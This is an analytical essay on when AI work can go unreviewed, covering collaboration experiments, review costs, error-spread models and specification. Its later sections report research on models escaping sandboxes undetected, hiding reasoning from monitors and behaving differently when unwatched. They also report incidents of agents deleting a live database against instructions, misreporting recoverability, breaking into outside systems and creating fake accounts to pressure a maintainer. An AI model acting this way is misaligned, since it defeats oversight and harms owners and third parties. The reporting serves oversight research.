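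Most of those experiments predate today's generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI only, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35.

The second figure is less reliable than the size of the collection suggests, because only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage by hand. Picking the better performer after seeing both scores also slightly overstates the winner's performance when the two scores are close. An organisation has to pick before it knows the scores, so it can use this finding only if it has already measured its AI and its reviewers on the same work.

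### Why people turn down good advice

People can lose accuracy by ignoring the AI when it is right, as well as by following it when it is wrong, as they did in the experiments on automation bias. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers to sort blurred images into 16 categories, such as "dog" and "oven". After choosing, each worker saw the AI's answer and could switch to it if it was different. Almog had told them that the AI was right 85% of the time.

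The workers' first choices were right 55% of the time and their final answers 79.1%. Always using the AI's answer would have given them about 85%. For every 1,000 images, an employer would pay for about seven hours of work and get 59 fewer correct labels than the AI could supply alone.

Some workers also knew that a human resources specialist would see how often they switched to the AI's answer, and that the specialist's scores influenced who would be rehired. They switched less, and their accuracy fell to 76.4%. They had reason to worry, because when rehired workers later rated other people's records, they marked someone down slightly more for adopting three extra AI answers than for getting one image wrong. Training people to recognise faults wouldn't help much with this, because these workers were partly trying to look confident.

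About a quarter of the workers whose switching stayed private reached the AI's accuracy. Some of them may have been good judges of when to switch. But each saw only 50 images, and a worker whose true accuracy was 79% would reach the AI's accuracy by luck roughly one time in seven.

### Giving each case to the person or the AI

A less drastic alternative to full automation is to leave some cases to the AI alone and others to people alone. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) worked out such a split in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, using an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers scored them against the combined judgement of five senior specialists.

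The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. The predictions helped when the AI was confident and hurt when it was uncertain. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight and treated it as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve their accuracy.

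Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, based on the AI's prediction and a cost of $10 per reading for a radiologist's time. For one condition, a clouding of the lungs, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. At those prices, a radiologist would have to prevent more than one miss in every ten readings to cover the cost of the time. As the cost of a miss rises, more cases should go to radiologists, but even when it is very high, they should decide only about half. They should read most of those without seeing the AI's prediction.

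This split comes from a calculation on the experimental data, and nobody has tried it on patients. The AI was an image classifier from 2019, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that their result may not carry over to generative AI. One of them, Pranav Rajpurkar, has since joined the physician Eric Topol in calling for clearly separate roles for radiologists and AI, according to Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025).

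*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) directly tested such a split in fact-checking. Untrained people judged whether statements were true, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which gave each statement a probability of being true. In the best arrangement, the AI decided alone if that probability was below 33% or above 69%, and people decided the rest.

| Who decides | Correct answers |
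|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its estimate | 74.9% |

Both mixed arrangements beat the AI alone, so the people contributed something. But almost all of the benefit came from sending them the right statements, and showing them the AI's estimate added only 0.2 points. Where the AI was confident, people made its answers worse, mostly because they trusted their own judgement too much. In the first round of the study, 29% of the statements that people called definitely false were true.

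GPT-4o is now an old model. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best arrangement would send people far fewer statements and would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. Professional fact-checkers might add more than these participants did, but a system combining AI and human review that was worth the effort in 2024 may no longer have been worth it by 2026, at least for this task.

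### The automation threshold

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, explain mathematically how an AI that helps a human can become one that does better without a human. Their model centres on the mistake the radiologists made, which was to treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own.

Suppose a person estimating how many weeks a project will take has 100 equally reliable clues. General background knowledge, which the AI shares, is worth another 100 clues. The AI also has its own clues, but the person already knows 67% of them.

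The person combines the AI's estimate with their own. They know how accurate the AI is, but they treat all its clues as new. If the AI has 130 clues, the person's own estimate already uses about 87 of them, so the person counts those 87 twice. When the two estimates agree, the person sees this as confirmation, although the agreement comes partly from the clues that both estimates use.

Let *h* be the person's evidence and *a* the AI's, both in hundreds of clues, and let λ be the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The model measures error as the average squared distance from the truth, scaled so that background knowledge alone gives an error of 1. The person's error alone is 1/(1 + *h*), and the AI's is 1/(1 + *a*). For a person who uses the AI's estimate but counts shared clues twice, it is

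1/*T* + 2λ*a*/*T*², where *T* = 1 + *h* + *a*

The first term is what the error would be if all the AI's clues were new. The second is the penalty for overlap, which includes both having fewer new clues and double counting the shared ones. The last column of the table is for a person who allows for the overlap correctly.

| AI's clues | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Person with AI, no double counting |
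|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 130 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.427 |

With 50 clues, the AI's help makes the person slightly worse. With 100, the AI is exactly as good as the person, and the two together do better than either would alone. With 130, the AI should work alone because the person, though still helped by the AI, now adds more error than information.

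To find the exact threshold, set the error of the AI alone below that of the assisted person. This simplifies to

*h*(1 + *h* + *a*) < 2λ*a*(1 + *a*)

As the AI improves, the left side grows in proportion to *a* and the right side with its square, so with any overlap the right side eventually becomes larger. In the example, this happens at about 110 clues. The AI only starts to help the person at 68 clues, so the assisted person is the best choice only within a fairly narrow range. With an overlap of 45%, the AI helps from the start and the threshold rises to about 155 clues. With an overlap above 75%, the assisted person is never the best choice, and the AI should take over as soon as it knows more than the person.

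Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better, which is too strong as a prediction about real jobs. The AI can reach the threshold only if it has access to enough clues, and some may be available only to people, such as how a patient looked and moved in the consulting room. People might also learn to allow for the overlap. In the model, someone who did this perfectly would always improve on the AI, but at 130 clues the improvement is only from 0.435 to 0.427, which may not be worth that person's salary.

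The model also describes a person weighing advice about a number, which is different from reading a finished contract and finding a missing clause. Nobody has yet measured the overlap for real occupations. The model is most useful as a warning that an AI can keep making people better at their work even after they should have left it to the AI.

### How much time review takes

Suppose an agent writes a notebook in 15 minutes and a data scientist needs 30 minutes to review it. Making the agent ten times faster would cut the total from 45 minutes to 31.5. Dropping the review instead would cut it to 15, and a company could then run as many agents as it liked without hiring more data scientists.

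Software teams are already reaching this limit. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) reports measurements by the company Faros AI, which followed 22,000 developers as their teams went from low to high use of AI. The median review time rose by 441.5%, and the teams merged 31% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program) without any review. According to Osmani, this happened because reviewers couldn't keep up, not because anyone had decided to stop reviewing.

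In the same measurements, incidents per pull request more than tripled, so teams may have spent some of the time they saved on repairs. Skipping half-hour reviews saves no time if it lets through one extra incident per 20 changes and each incident takes ten hours to fix. But these teams had changed a lot at once, and the figures can't show how many of the incidents came from code that nobody had read, rather than from code that somebody had read too quickly.

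More code also doesn't mean much more finished work. The analytics company GitClear, which Osmani also cites, found that daily AI users wrote about four times as much code as non-users, but were only about 12% more productive than they had been a year earlier. Part of that gain may have arisen because stronger developers are more likely to use AI. If most of the extra code adds little value, a team could reduce its reviewers' workload by asking the agents to write less.

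*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that in mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents in public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for code written by people, but agents' pull requests were still merging several times faster than human ones.

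The data don't show why the projects changed course, so this wasn't necessarily a failed experiment. Unread code may have caused them trouble, or agents may have moved from hobby projects into ones that reviewed everything anyway. The comparison with people's work also depends on what counts as independent review. For 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

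Teams can also get faster while keeping the review. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, with no change in patients' death rate. Much of this increase probably came from sharing the scans among fewer radiologists, because the total number of scans rose by only 16% and the speed of diagnosis stayed the same. The study is therefore a weaker answer to the argument from speed than the near doubling alone would be.

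The radiologists also came to disagree with the AI less often. They rejected 30% of the clots it reported at first, and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust it, or they may have stopped looking as hard. If they were looking less hard, the hospitals were moving closer to using the AI unsupervised while still paying for a review.

### What average accuracy leaves out

All the accuracy figures above treat all errors equally. Vaccaro and colleagues say that people may be worth keeping in high-stakes work, even where the AI is more accurate and cheaper, if they prevent rare but very damaging errors.

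In the image-sorting results, the AI alone makes 150 errors per 1,000 images, and the workers with AI make 209. Suppose that five of the AI's 150 errors each do as much harm as 100 ordinary ones, and that the workers catch four of those five and add no serious errors of their own. The AI's errors would then do as much harm as 645 ordinary errors, and the workers' errors as much as 308, so the workers with AI would do less than half the harm despite making more errors.

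This reply depends on people being good at catching serious errors in particular, and high stakes don't ensure that they are. The radiology calculation left about half of the cases to the AI however heavily it weighted a missed diagnosis, because the AI was better at those cases than the radiologists were. Serious errors also aren't always obvious. The leaked label made the quitting model worthless, and most of the experts who built such a model missed it. An organisation therefore needs a separate hit rate for rare, severe errors, which takes many planted errors to measure. It also has to count harm to people outside the organisation, which an employer's own figures leave out.

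Reports of success with unreviewed work need some scepticism too, because a team that doesn't read its AI's work knows only about the faults that have surfaced. In the first months, the team may report the same success whether the program has few hidden faults or many. There are also commercial interests on both sides. Faros AI sells products to teams with this problem, as Osmani notes, and the companies that sell agents want customers to trust the agents with more work.

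Besides catching faults, reviewing each other's changes teaches developers how a program works and teaches new colleagues the trade. A team that stops reviewing changes may save time for a year and then find that nobody understands the program well enough to repair it when the agent can't. The accuracy experiments would not detect this because they measure one task at a time.

### Where the case is strongest

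The case for leaving AI work unreviewed is strongest when an organisation has compared its AI with its own reviewers on the same work and found the AI clearly better. The comparison is easiest with large numbers of similar items whose correct answers eventually become known, such as labelled images. The errors should also do little harm and be easy to undo, like a wrongly sorted photograph that someone can correct the next day.

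Leaving AI work unreviewed makes more sense when the reviewers know nothing relevant that the AI doesn't. If they do know something it doesn't, giving the AI that information may be better than having someone read every result. If the AI's stated confidence is reliable, the organisation can release the confident answers and send the doubtful ones to reviewers, as in the fact-checking experiment.

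For software, Osmani would consider how much damage a failure could do, how long the code will be used, and how many people need to understand it. Someone building a small tool for their own use can reasonably rely on automated tests without reading the code. A team that will maintain a payment system for ten years can't safely do the same, even if the same agent wrote both.

The quitting model is a poor candidate to leave unreviewed, because the company would find out only after a year how often it was wrong. By then, managers might have passed people over for promotion because of its predictions. The product manager who can't spot the leaked label adds no protection by reading the notebook, but that doesn't mean the notebook is good enough to use.

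## What are the risks when nobody checks?

Accuracy figures count each error once, but an error in unreviewed work can do damage each time someone relies on it. Suppose the personnel department plans next year's hiring around the predictions in the unread notebook, and the finance department sets a budget from the hiring plan. The budget is wrong because an agent invented a label months earlier, even though nobody in finance made a mistake.

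### Errors that build on unreviewed errors

Errors can pile up faster when agents do every step. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models a chain of agents that each lose a fixed share ε of what remains of the person's original intent. After *k* agents, the share lost is 1 − (1 − ε)^*k*. If each agent loses 3%, five agents together lose about 14% and ten lose about 26%. This assumes small, steady losses that no later agent repairs. A single error can be much worse, since something like an invented label makes everything built on it worthless.

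An agent can also repeat one error many times. The same book describes an imaginary purchasing agent that reads a misleading page from a supplier and places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. A clerk who misread the page might place one bad order, but the agent keeps ordering until somebody corrects the page or stops the agent.

The book expresses the trade-off as an average cost per action, written here with slightly different letters:

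*T*(*a*) = *r*(1 − *a*) + *g*·*a*(1 + β*a*)

Here *a* is the share of actions left unreviewed, *r* is the cost of reviewing one action, *g* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action if errors don't spread, and β is how strongly errors spread. The first term is the cost of review. The second is the harm, which grows faster than *a* because an unreviewed action can pass its errors on to other unreviewed actions.

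The slope of this curve is −*r* + *g* + 2β*ga*. Setting it to zero gives the cheapest share to leave unreviewed:

*a*\* = (*r* − *g*)/(2β*g*)

At that share, the harm added by leaving one more action unreviewed equals the cost of reviewing it. If *g* is at least *r*, the organisation should review everything, and if the formula gives more than 1, it should review nothing.

With *r* = 1, *g* = 0.3 and β = 1.5, *a*\* is 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, so the organisation should review about 22% of the actions. In the table, *r* and *g* stay the same and the spread varies.

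| Spread of errors (β) | Best share to leave unreviewed | Cost at that share | Cost with no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 78% | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 39% | 0.86 | 1.20 |
| 6 | 19% | 0.93 | 2.10 |

In the second row, the best policy costs only about 3% less than reviewing nothing, so dropping review would hardly matter. In the last row, dropping review would more than double the cost. Greater harm per action has a similar effect. With *g* = 0.8 and β = 1.5, the organisation should leave only 8% unreviewed, and reviewing nothing would again double the cost.

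This is a conceptual model without data, and the book acknowledges that nobody has estimated its parameters. An organisation can't look up its own β, so it can't use the 0.78 to decide how much to review.

The formula also leaves out how soon a reviewer finds an error, which matters a lot when the agent keeps repeating it. If someone read a random 22% of the purchasing agent's orders as it placed them, they would see an overpriced one after four or five orders on average. They would catch the problem after five or six orders if they recognised it 80% of the time, and after about 11 if they recognised it 40% of the time, still far fewer than all 40. But these figures assume that the reviewer has an independent chance of recognising the problem in each order they read. A reviewer who doesn't know the market price will miss it every time, and all 40 orders will go through.

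### Who pays when a firm skips the check

The discussion so far has assumed that the organisation suffers all the harm from its own errors. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026; AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) looks at what happens when other people suffer some of it. The paper starts with two costs for each task.

The cost to automate is the amount of information the task involves, divided by the available computing power times the available knowledge. It falls as computers and data improve. The cost to verify is

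wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

The feedback delay is the time until it becomes clear whether the work was right. It may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for an investment. A long delay makes verification burdensome even when reading the work takes half an hour, because whoever approves it remains responsible for it until the outcome is known. Experience reduces this burden because an expert can often foresee the outcome.

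A firm automates a task if the cost to automate is below the wage. It has the work verified if the cost to verify is below its verification budget, which is the most it will pay for a check. This sorts tasks into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

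The model that predicts which employees will quit probably belongs in the runaway risk zone, because an agent can build it in minutes but the company has to wait a year to check its predictions against who left.

The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. Suppose agents can do 60% of tasks cheaply and people can afford to verify 50%, but only 30% are in both groups. The gap is 10 percentage points, but 30% of all tasks are cheap to automate and too expensive to verify. That 30% is the more worrying figure, and Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that it differs from the gap.

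Verification by an expert may cost more or less than by a junior, depending on the expert's pay. Suppose a firm pays a junior $200 to verify a task. An expert with four times the experience, who takes a quarter of the time at three times the wage, does it for $150 (200 × 3 ÷ 4). At five times the junior's wage, the expert costs $250. A firm with a budget of $220 could afford the expert at the lower wage but not at the higher one.

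Catalini and colleagues think the wages of scarce experts may rise faster than their experience, which would leave the most demanding work unverified. In this example, the firm could still afford the junior. But the formula assumes that experience only makes reviewers faster, so that a junior with enough time could do the same check. Evidence from radiology and data science suggests otherwise, because some inexperienced reviewers could hardly tell good work from bad. The firm might therefore pay $200 for a sign-off that gives it very little protection.

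### The "Trojan Horse" externality

An externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Catalini and colleagues use the name "Trojan Horse" externality for unverified AI work that passes its tests and meets its targets but fails to do what people wanted. They calculate its size as

*X* = (1 − τ)(1 − *s*)*L*

where *L* is the amount of work agents do, *s* is the share of it that people verify, and τ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the agents follow human intentions. Suppose τ is 0.9 and people verify 600 of 1,000 units of work. Then *X* is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000, or 40. If the agents' work triples but people can still verify only 600 units, *X* rises to 240. The amount of work has tripled, but the externality has grown sixfold.

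A firm may profit from skipping a check even when the check prevents more damage than it costs, because others bear part of the damage. Suppose checking an item costs $100, 2% of items contain an error that does $20,000 of damage, and the check catches 80% of these errors. The check then prevents an average of $320 of damage per item. But if the firm bears only a fifth of the damage, the check saves it just $64. By skipping it, the firm gains an average of $36 per item, while everyone else loses $256.

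The firm would start checking once it bore about 31% of the damage, which is one reason liability rules matter. It is in a similar position to the worker who chose not to check because the employer had more at stake.

Catalini and colleagues give two further reasons why firms will check too little. A firm that checks AI work pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit, because other firms can use the tools and knowledge its checks produce. Buyers also can't easily tell checked work from unchecked, so cheap unchecked work may drive careful suppliers out of the market.

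The historical examples support this argument unevenly. In 2021 the property company Zillow closed its home-buying business after its pricing model had overvalued houses. The error stayed hidden for a while, but Zillow bore the loss itself, so the case is weak evidence that firms push losses onto others. The flash crash of 2010 is a better example. Trading algorithms reacted to a large sale and to each other, and within minutes the disruption had spread through the American stock market.

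Firms might avoid the high cost of human checks by having one AI check another, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two may share blind spots. Suppose an AI gets 10% of tasks wrong, and a second AI misses 20% of those errors. If the second AI is equally likely to miss an error whatever its cause, 2% of tasks end up wrong. If half the errors come from a misunderstanding that both AIs share, and the checker misses all of those, the figure is 6%.

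The check still helps, but a manager who expects 2% will be overconfident. Catalini and colleagues go further and assume that relying on AI checks makes agents drift much faster from human intentions. They don't measure this, and in the coding experiment described earlier, Anthropic's automated checker stopped far more dangerous commands than people did.

### Where future reviewers would come from

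Leaving AI work unreviewed may also make it harder to bring review back later. Catalini and colleagues argue that people become expert by doing routine work, so a firm that hands this work to AI stops training the people who could one day check it. They call this the missing junior loop.

In the simple version of their model, people gain experience from hands-on work and from deliberate practice, and lose a fixed share of it each year. Experience settles at the point where gains and losses balance:

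(time on work + time on practice) ÷ yearly loss

Suppose people spend 60% of their time on hands-on work and 10% on practice, and lose 10% of their experience each year. Their experience levels off at the equivalent of 7 years of full-time work. If AI takes over two thirds of the hands-on work, it levels off at 3 years, and the cost of verifying work more than doubles if wages stay the same. People would have to spend half their time on practice to get back to 7 years.

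Catalini and colleagues point out that AI could supply some of that practice through simulations. But they doubt that simulations can take people beyond what is already known, because AI could do any task that a computer can simulate perfectly.

A study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where AI mostly replaces people's work, while employment was stable or growing where it mostly supports their judgement. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* quotes Catalini as saying that the career ladder is breaking.

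This evidence is about jobs, and a shortage of capable reviewers would appear only years later. The model also gives an hour of routine work the same weight as an hour of difficult work, which may exaggerate the loss if AI takes over the most routine tasks first. The studies of deskilling described earlier had mixed results. The argument is most convincing for firms that stop hiring beginners, because people who never do the work can't learn from it.

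The second argument is that when today's experts correct an AI's work, their corrections can become training data that helps the next AI do without them. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse. An expert who refuses to correct the AI gains little, because a competitor will sell the same knowledge. So each expert has a reason to keep correcting it, even if experts as a group would be better off withholding what they know.

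The effect on safety depends on how the firm uses the knowledge. If the firm uses it only to make the AI more capable, the measurability gap may widen. But experts' corrections can also make errors easier to find, and Catalini and colleagues themselves recommend collecting well-checked records for this purpose. The experts may lose income either way.

### Does unverified work really add nothing?

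Much of the pessimism in this model comes from the assumption that unverified AI work contributes nothing to output, however good it is. Catalini and colleagues' production equation adds only verified AI work to human work.

Suppose a correct notebook is worth five hours to the company and a faulty one loses it ten. If the agent gets 2% wrong, 100 unread notebooks contain 98 correct ones worth 490 hours and two faulty ones that lose 20, a net gain of 470 hours. The model would include the two faulty notebooks in the externality but omit the 98 correct ones.

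These notebooks would have no net value if each faulty one lost the company about 245 hours. If each lost 1,000 hours, the company would be 1,510 hours worse off than without the agent. Unreviewed work can therefore have a large positive or negative value, depending on how often it is wrong and how much damage each error does. The AI that sorted images correctly 85% of the time was clearly useful without review.

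The assumption also conflicts with the same paper's prediction of a "hollow economy," in which measured output booms while agents produce work of little real value. In Catalini and colleagues' equations, unverified work can't raise output, so it can't directly cause that boom. They could resolve the conflict by separating recorded output from real output, but they use one symbol for both.

It is a mistake to count all verified work as productive, because a reviewer who approved everything would then make worthless notebooks count as valuable. A better measure would count correct work as a gain and faulty work as a loss, whether or not anyone had reviewed it, and credit reviewers only for the faults they stopped.

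With that correction, the claim that human checking strictly limits what an economy can gain from AI no longer holds. The argument about incentives still holds, because the firm in the $100 example skips a worthwhile check even though most of its unchecked work is good. That argument explains well why firms may check too little, but it doesn't measure by how much.

### Faults that depend on whether anyone is looking

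An organisation that stops reviewing every item can still check a random sample. If the sample contains few errors, the rest probably does too. Sampling works for ordinary mistakes, which are about as common in checked work as in unchecked work. It may fail if an AI has picked up goals or habits in training that its developers didn't intend, and acts on them mainly when nobody is watching.

Catalini and colleagues cite experiments in which models hid the real reason for an action from their supervisors, or behaved differently when they believed nobody was monitoring them. These tests were artificial and don't measure how often this happens in an office. But they show that finding no problems in a sample of an AI's work is weaker evidence than it appears, because the AI may behave well only in the work it expects people to check.

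Catalini and colleagues describe alignment, meaning how closely an AI follows human intentions, as something people have to maintain. In their equation, it settles at a level of

oversight time ÷ (oversight time + η × measurability gap)

where η is how easily the AI drifts. With η set to 1 and a gap of 0.4, alignment settles at 0.2 if people spend 10% of their time on oversight and at 0.56 if they spend half. Nobody has measured η, though, and the equation doesn't explain why the same trained model should become less faithful just because people check less of its work. It makes more sense over several generations of models, if developers train each new one on work that nobody checked.

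Automated monitors offer another safeguard when people no longer read the work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes the usual arrangement in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). One AI model reads another's actions and written reasoning and tries to stop it before it does harm. AISI uses "monitorability" to mean how well people or systems can tell what an AI is doing. Its *Technical primer* (2026) includes ordinary mistakes among the things a monitor may need to detect.

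AISI's tests suggest that this safeguard is getting weaker. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. A Chinese news article about their work, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives several of the figures.

One risk is that a monitor or human reviewer who relies on a model's written reasoning will have less to go on if the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model that AISI tested could solve only problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

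Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, but they still struggled to do so when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't show how often models would do this without the instruction.

In another test, researchers told models to try to escape a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor saw only the models' actions. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. An even newer model, which AISI doesn't identify, did so in 32%.

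The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI was also testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. An organisation that stops human review because it has a good monitor should therefore retest the monitor with each new model.

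### Accidents with unreviewed agents

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was using the agent to build an application. Lemkin said publicly that the agent had violated an instruction to make no changes without permission. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it. The immediate cause of the deletion was that the agent could change the live database directly. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones.

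A year later, while OpenAI was testing its models for safety, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the models acted autonomously. The damage fell on an outside company, as in the argument about externalities. Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, writes that OpenAI itself listed better monitoring among the measures that might have prevented the break-in.

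AISI had an accident of its own later that month. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test that AISI ran 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. The technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), counts 19 instances between 25 and 28 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and contained the incident within about an hour.

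In the most serious case, according to a later investigation by AISI (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an outside software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm from any of the cases.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had switched off some of the models' safeguards and deliberately given the agents internet access, without telling them explicitly what they must not do there. AISI thinks these factors, among others, may have contributed, according to the legal news service Out-Law. Few offices would switch off the safeguards, but many give agents internet access without saying clearly what is off limits.

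These three accidents show that an agent can do something nobody asked for, not just make a small error in its assigned task. They can't show how common such events are, because two happened during tests of what the models could do, and accidents attract more attention than uneventful days.

### Would a reviewer have stopped them?

Supporters of unsupervised deployment can reply that a human reviewer would often have made no difference. A reviewer who can't recognise a fault will approve it, and the organisation then pays for both the review and the damage.

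The error-spread formula can illustrate this if reviewers catch only some of the errors and the rest spread as before. With *r* = 1, *g* = 0.8, β = 1.5 and no false alarms, reviewing nothing costs 2.0 per action. Reviewing everything costs about 1.2 if reviewers catch 80% of the errors, about 1.9 if they catch 40%, and 3.0 if they catch none. Reviewers who catch 40% therefore save only about 0.1 per action, which a few false alarms would cancel.

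The reply is strongest when the fault is as hard to see as the leaked label, but it also applies to long sequences of small steps. Someone asked to approve everything AISI's agents did over several days would probably have become careless long before the end, as the coding testers did late in their sessions.

Lemkin's accident is different because refusing a request to delete the only live copy of your data takes no database expertise, provided the request makes the deletion clear. Some people would still have clicked "approve", as most of the coding testers did. Unlike the testers, Lemkin had his own data to lose and had already told the agent to stop making changes.

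The reply also fails for the software project that Mythos 5 targeted. The agent's code could take effect only if the maintainer accepted it, and it never took effect. The maintainer had to judge only one proposed change, in a project they presumably knew well, and didn't have to follow everything the agent had done beforehand. If the project had accepted changes automatically, the agent wouldn't have needed the fake accounts.

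## What can experts achieve by specifying the work in advance?

The maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted had to judge the agent's code when it arrived. Under expert specification, experts instead write down the requirements before the work starts, and a machine does most of the checking. But the machine checks only those requirements, so it misses any problem they don't cover.

### From a request to an automatic check

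Suppose a payroll manager asks an agent to write a script that calculates weekly pay as "the hourly rate, plus time and a half for overtime".

Specifying work starts with eliciting requirements, which means finding out what people need, including what they take for granted. For example, somebody asks the manager when overtime begins, and the manager says after 40 hours in a week. Somebody then writes down the criteria: employees earn their hourly rate for the first 40 hours of a week and 1.5 times that rate for every hour above 40.

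To check these criteria automatically, the company has to turn them into a form that a machine can apply. The simplest form is a set of tests, each of which pairs an input with the correct output. For an employee who earns $20 an hour, they might be:

| Hours on the timesheet | Required pay |
|---|---|
| 38 | $760 |
| 40 | $800 |
| 45 | $950 |

Where there is no single correct output, experts can write a rubric, a list of criteria for a person or an AI model to score, like the one that doctors wrote for HealthBench. A rubric could cover whether the payslip explains the overtime clearly. The strictest form is a formal property, a statement that has to hold for every possible input. If *h* is the number of hours on the timesheet, the overtime rule becomes

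pay = rate × (*h* + 0.5 × max(0, *h* − 40))

The last term adds half an hour's pay for each hour above 40, and nothing if there are none. The tests try only three values of *h*, but a proof that the script has this property would cover every value.

The agent now writes the script, and a test program runs it on the three timesheets. If a result is wrong, the agent gets the error and tries again. The last step is acceptance, and the company has to decide beforehand what happens once every test passes. In this example, the script starts paying people without anyone having read it.

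### The case nobody mentioned

The script passes all three tests. Then, in a week with a public holiday, an employee gets eight hours of holiday pay and works 36 hours on the other days. The timesheet shows 44 hours, so the script pays 40 hours at $20 and four at $30, or $920. But the company's policy counts only hours actually worked towards overtime, so the right amount is 44 × $20, or $880.

The payroll manager has applied this policy for years and never thought to mention it. A programmer who reviewed the script line by line would find nothing wrong either, because it does exactly what the criteria say. Even a proof of the formal property would not help, since the property treats all hours on the timesheet alike. The correct one separates the hours worked, *w*, from the holiday hours, *v*:

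pay = rate × (*w* + *v* + 0.5 × max(0, *w* − 40))

Once somebody has noticed the problem, adding a test prevents it for every employee and in every later version of the script, whereas a reviewer who corrected the payslip would have fixed only that payslip.

*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) suggests giving a specification to two independent engineers or AI models and comparing what they build, to look for such gaps before they cost money. If one script pays $920 for the holiday week and the other $880, the specification was ambiguous. But if both builders assume that every hour on the timesheet counts, their scripts will agree on the wrong amount.

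Monperrus advises keeping a specification under 1,500 words, describing what the program should do rather than how, and covering everything it does. In Monperrus's experiment, Claude Code built a small coding agent from a 926-word specification, and that agent then built another from the same text. Monperrus checked both by hand and found that they satisfied the specification. Monperrus concludes that people should review the specification instead of the code, but warns that an error in it will spread to every program generated from it.

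### How much a specification has to include

A description that is clear to a colleague can still leave out information an agent needs. Paltenghi and Chandra (2026), in *AfterVibe*, tested this at Meta with 72 coding projects that developers had done in conversation with an AI. A model turned each conversation and the resulting code into a specification. Another agent then rebuilt the work from the specification without seeing the conversation or that code.

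Paltenghi and Chandra scored each rebuild from 0 to 6, based on tests, a list of required behaviours and an overall comparison with the original. The average was 5.06, and it rose to 5.74 after they revised the weaker specifications. On average, the specifications were 5.6 times shorter than the code changes they described.

In one project, a developer had rewritten a tool that deletes leftover records. The rebuild from the full specification scored 6, while a rebuild from the developer's own summary scored 0.5. The summary explained the main idea well but left out details, such as the requirement that the tool count failed reads separately from failed deletions. The developer had written it for colleagues who could look at the code, so this was a hard test, but many requests to agents are no more detailed.

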